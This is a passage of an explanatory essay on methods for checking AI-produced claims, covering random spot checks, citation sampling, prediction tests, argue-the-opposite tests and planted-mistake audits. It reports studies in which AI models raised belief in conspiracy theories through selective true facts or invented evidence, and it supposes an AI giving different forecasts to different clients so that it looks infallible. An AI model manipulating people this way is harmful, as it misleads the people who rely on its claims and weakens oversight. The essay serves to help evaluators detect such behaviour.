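Both examples use random checks, but a wrong entry anywhere in a matrix product shows up in at least half of the possible coin tosses, while a conflict in the schedule shows up in only one of the 20 requirements. Before relying on a sample, an evaluator should therefore ask what share of the possible checks a false claim would fail. Phoning five randomly chosen interviewees will probably expose someone who invented half the interviews in a report, but reading five random pages of a long proof will probably miss a single wrong sign.

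When a mistake may be confined to one place, an evaluator can check everything, as a proof assistant does, or look for a test that would fail if there were a mistake anywhere. For example, an auditor who looks at 50 of a club's 2,000 payments will probably miss a single wrong one. But a wrong amount anywhere will stop the accounts from matching the bank balance, unless another mistake cancels it out.

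An evaluator can pursue a suspicion if she fixes in advance the chance that each round will use a random check, and in the other rounds she can ask whatever the conversation suggests. If that chance is one half and the check is Freivalds' test, she needs 11 passes instead of five to reach a score of 20, because the score is based on the worst case, in which a false claim would pass every question she chose herself.

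### Where the numbers come from

To get a verdict from the theory, the evaluator has to supply the error limits. Algebra guarantees that a wrong product passes Freivalds' test at most half the time, but nothing guarantees that a person will carry out 98% of the rounds correctly. A good average on ordinary tasks doesn't establish that figure, because it has to hold even against an AI that gives accurate answers in a form that is easy to misread. For a literature review or a forecast, nobody knows the chance that a false claim will pass a given check. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements, which may have no definite truth value.

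The simulations involved only AIs. In each one, an AI answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a second AI questioned it before deciding whether to accept its answers. The second AI could ask anything and had no required checks or score to reach. The table shows how often it accepted the first AI's original answer.

| Questions | Answering AI | Questioning AI | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
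|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence on the first set of questions but worthless on the harder set. An evaluator who saw only its verdicts could not have told whether they were reliable. These results suggest that unstructured questioning is a poor substitute for the protocol, but they can't confirm the theorems, because the AI verifiers didn't follow the protocol.

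### Judging an argument one step at a time

An evaluator can also divide an ordinary argument into steps and have people judge them separately. The research organisation Ought tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. The judges hadn't read the review, and each judgement covered a single step. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

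The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges gave very different probabilities for the same step, so the verdict depended on how the researchers combined them. With one rule for combining them, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. With a stricter rule, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, it accepted one false claim but rejected 14 true ones.

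Some mistakes happened because a quotation meant something else in context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but Ebert was describing immature adults, one of whom had finished college. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges also failed to notice that an argument lacked evidence it needed. The second expert could rarely help, because he could only answer with quotations and there was nothing to quote.

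This was a small exploratory study, and Ought's own staff wrote the arguments. Still, it shows that a false claim about a film can be supported by steps that each look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the others. Freivalds' test has an advantage that most arguments lack, because any correct use of it has a known chance of exposing a wrong product.

### Tracing a sample of citations

Most claims have no equivalent of Freivalds' test. But an evaluator can still prefer tests that false claims are more likely to fail than true ones, and consider how a false claim might pass them.

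If a report has hundreds of citations, an evaluator can pick 30 at random and check whether each source supports the sentence beside it. This will usually expose a producer that often invents or misreports sources. If all 30 are accurate, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the others are wrong. The report's most important citation could still be wrong if it wasn't in the sample, so she should check that one too.

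Accurate citations can also support a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI systems discussed conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief in it rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of its supporting claims that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

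To catch selective citation, the evaluator has to sample from the evidence instead of from the report. Suppose an AI cites 12 studies in favour of a reading programme. She could search a research database for every trial of the programme, pick ten at random, and check whether the report mentions the ones with bad results. If it leaves most of them out, the report is misleading even if all 12 citations are accurate. This test fails if the unfavourable trials were never published.

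### Predictions and rewordings

An explanation can fit the past and still be wrong, so an evaluator can ask what it predicts. Suppose an AI says that the sinks in a hospital's wards are spreading an infection, and predicts that infections will fall next month if the hospital replaces them. If the sinks are to blame, this prediction has perhaps an 80% chance of coming true. But outbreaks often fade anyway, so it might have a 60% chance even if the sinks are harmless. If the evaluator started at even odds, a correct prediction would raise the probability that the AI is right to only 57%.

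The hospital could replace the sinks in half the wards, chosen at random, and ask the AI to predict the difference between the two halves. If a large difference has an 80% chance of appearing when the sinks are to blame and a 10% chance when they aren't, finding one raises the probability that they are to blame from 50% to 89%. The evaluator should write down the prediction and what would count as failure before the work begins.

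The evaluator also needs to know how many predictions the AI has made. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an AI that sends a different set to each of 1,024 clients will look infallible to the one who gets the correct set. Even an honest prediction may come true for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it, and some claims yield no predictions that anyone can check soon.

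Rewording a question is a quicker check. An evaluator might ask an AI for the probability that a bridge will need major repairs within ten years and, in a new conversation, for the probability that it won't. If the AI answers 70% and 60%, she can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about bridges. She should repeat both questions several times in case the inconsistency is random.

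Like a flip test, this test misses any mistake the AI makes consistently. A failure also doesn't show which answer was wrong, so an evaluator who rejects both may discard a correct one.

### Having the AI argue the opposite

An evaluator who finds an AI's argument convincing can ask the AI to argue for the opposite conclusion. If she finds that argument just as convincing, her first reaction was better evidence of the AI's skill at persuasion than of the claim's truth. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden uses the term *asymmetric persuasion* for how well an AI can persuade people of true things compared with how well it can persuade them of anything.

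Researchers can measure how well people tell sound claims from persuasive ones by using questions with checkable answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz that included trivia and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Most of them chatted with a persuader during the quiz, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The researchers chose at random whether to tell the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and paid the human persuaders when they succeeded.

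| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than humans in both directions, but its advantage was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. If a persuader is equally likely to argue for either answer and the quiz taker ends up agreeing, the answer has a 66% chance of being right when the persuader is Claude and a 71% chance when it is a human. Agreement was therefore slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right when Claude had argued for it. The model dates from 2024. Its influence declined during the quiz, while human influence didn't.

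Costello and colleagues gave four more recent models permission to invent evidence and found that they differed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 17 when it argued against them. Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points and lowered it by 19, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Someone who found one of the first three models convincing would have learned little about whether the theory was true.

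An evaluator could use the test on a claim whose truth she doesn't know by randomly assigning colleagues to read either the argument for it or the argument against it. Unlike the judge in a debate, each colleague would see only one side. If both arguments are equally persuasive, she should ignore persuasiveness and look for a different check.

If one side is more persuasive, the evaluator still has to find out why. A model like GPT-5.2 may refuse to argue for a claim because it is false, or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. A model may also argue less persuasively for a false claim when told to defend it than when it believes it. Finnveden's essay suggests another test that avoids this problem. Researchers could let people talk to an AI about a subject and then ask them related questions with known answers. If the conversation makes their answers worse, the AI may be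 misleading them, even if each of its statements is true.

### Planting mistakes

The tests so far examine the producer, but someone can also test the evaluator by planting mistakes in the work and counting how many she catches. Whoever plants them has to keep a list so that none stays in the finished work.

Suppose she catches 18 out of 20 mistakes. Her best estimate is that she catches 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. An evaluator who catches only 68% of mistakes would still find 18 or more out of 20 about one time in 40, and one who catches 98.8% would find 18 or fewer about as often. If she catches 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

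Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones because earlier readers have already missed them, and testing a checker on more planted mistakes doesn't remove this difference. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on both kinds. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 published AI papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The result on planted mistakes doesn't show what share of the real ones it found. If it found 60% of them too, it missed about 175, but if it found only 30%, it missed about 614.

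Missing information is especially hard to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 mistakes in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, which supports using more than one. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. Ought's judges also had trouble noticing missing information.

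Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more mistakes than a reviewer from a different model family, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Only the other reviewer's reviews significantly improved accuracy. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a better design, with 45 papers that contain planted mistakes and 15 clean copies in each of two fields, so it can measure both missed mistakes and false alarms.

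Planting mistakes may also change how carefully people or AI systems check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer knew how common mistakes were, and it nearly always checked either every figure or none, depending on whether checking seemed worthwhile. If a company plants mistakes in a tenth of its reports and says so, its reviewers may work harder during the test than they do afterwards. The company would get a more realistic result by planting fewer mistakes and not announcing when. It could also use real mistakes that got past an earlier review, as long as the evaluator hasn't heard about them.

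### A fair comparison of AI and human claims

None of these studies shows whether AI claims are easier or harder to check than human ones. Liu and colleagues came closest, because their AI and human persuaders argued about the same questions. The quiz takers' false acceptance rate was 46% with Claude and 35% with humans, and their false rejection rate was 11% with Claude and 15% with humans. But the researchers didn't let them search the web, so the experiment measured how well people resist persuasion when they can't check anything.

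A fairer experiment would start with several hundred questions whose answers the researchers know and the evaluators don't, such as whether a program contains a certain flaw or what an unpublished trial found. Human specialists and AI systems would answer each one as well as they could. The researchers would then choose right and wrong answers from both groups, matched by topic and difficulty. The wrong answers should be sincere mistakes, because someone told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from someone who believes it. The researchers could test deliberate deception with a smaller set of wrong answers that the specialists and AI systems were told to defend.

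Each evaluator would see only one answer to any question, without knowing who wrote it. All evaluators would have the same time for each answer, including time spent looking for evidence. Otherwise an AI that wrote four times as much as a human would also get four times as much scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues propose the same rule for a study comparing ways of reviewing an AI's work, and would randomly assign people to each method within groups of similar expertise.

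Half the evaluators would get only the written answer. The others would also get whatever access the producer can offer, which could include logs and the chance to rerun the question with one detail changed for an AI, or notes and an interview for a human. Evaluators with this access would know whether the producer was an AI or a human, but the comparison would test what each side of the dispute claims. The pessimists should expect more false acceptances of AI answers when evaluators have only the text. The optimists should expect access to reduce false acceptances more for AI answers than for human ones.

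The researchers would report both error rates for each group. They would need about 350 independent judgements of wrong answers from each kind of producer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false acceptance rates of 30% and 40%. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same evaluator aren't independent.

The experiment would be least informative about questions that nobody can settle yet. Researchers could learn more about these by collecting answers to them, having evaluators accept or reject the answers immediately, and scoring those verdicts a year later, once the outcomes are known.
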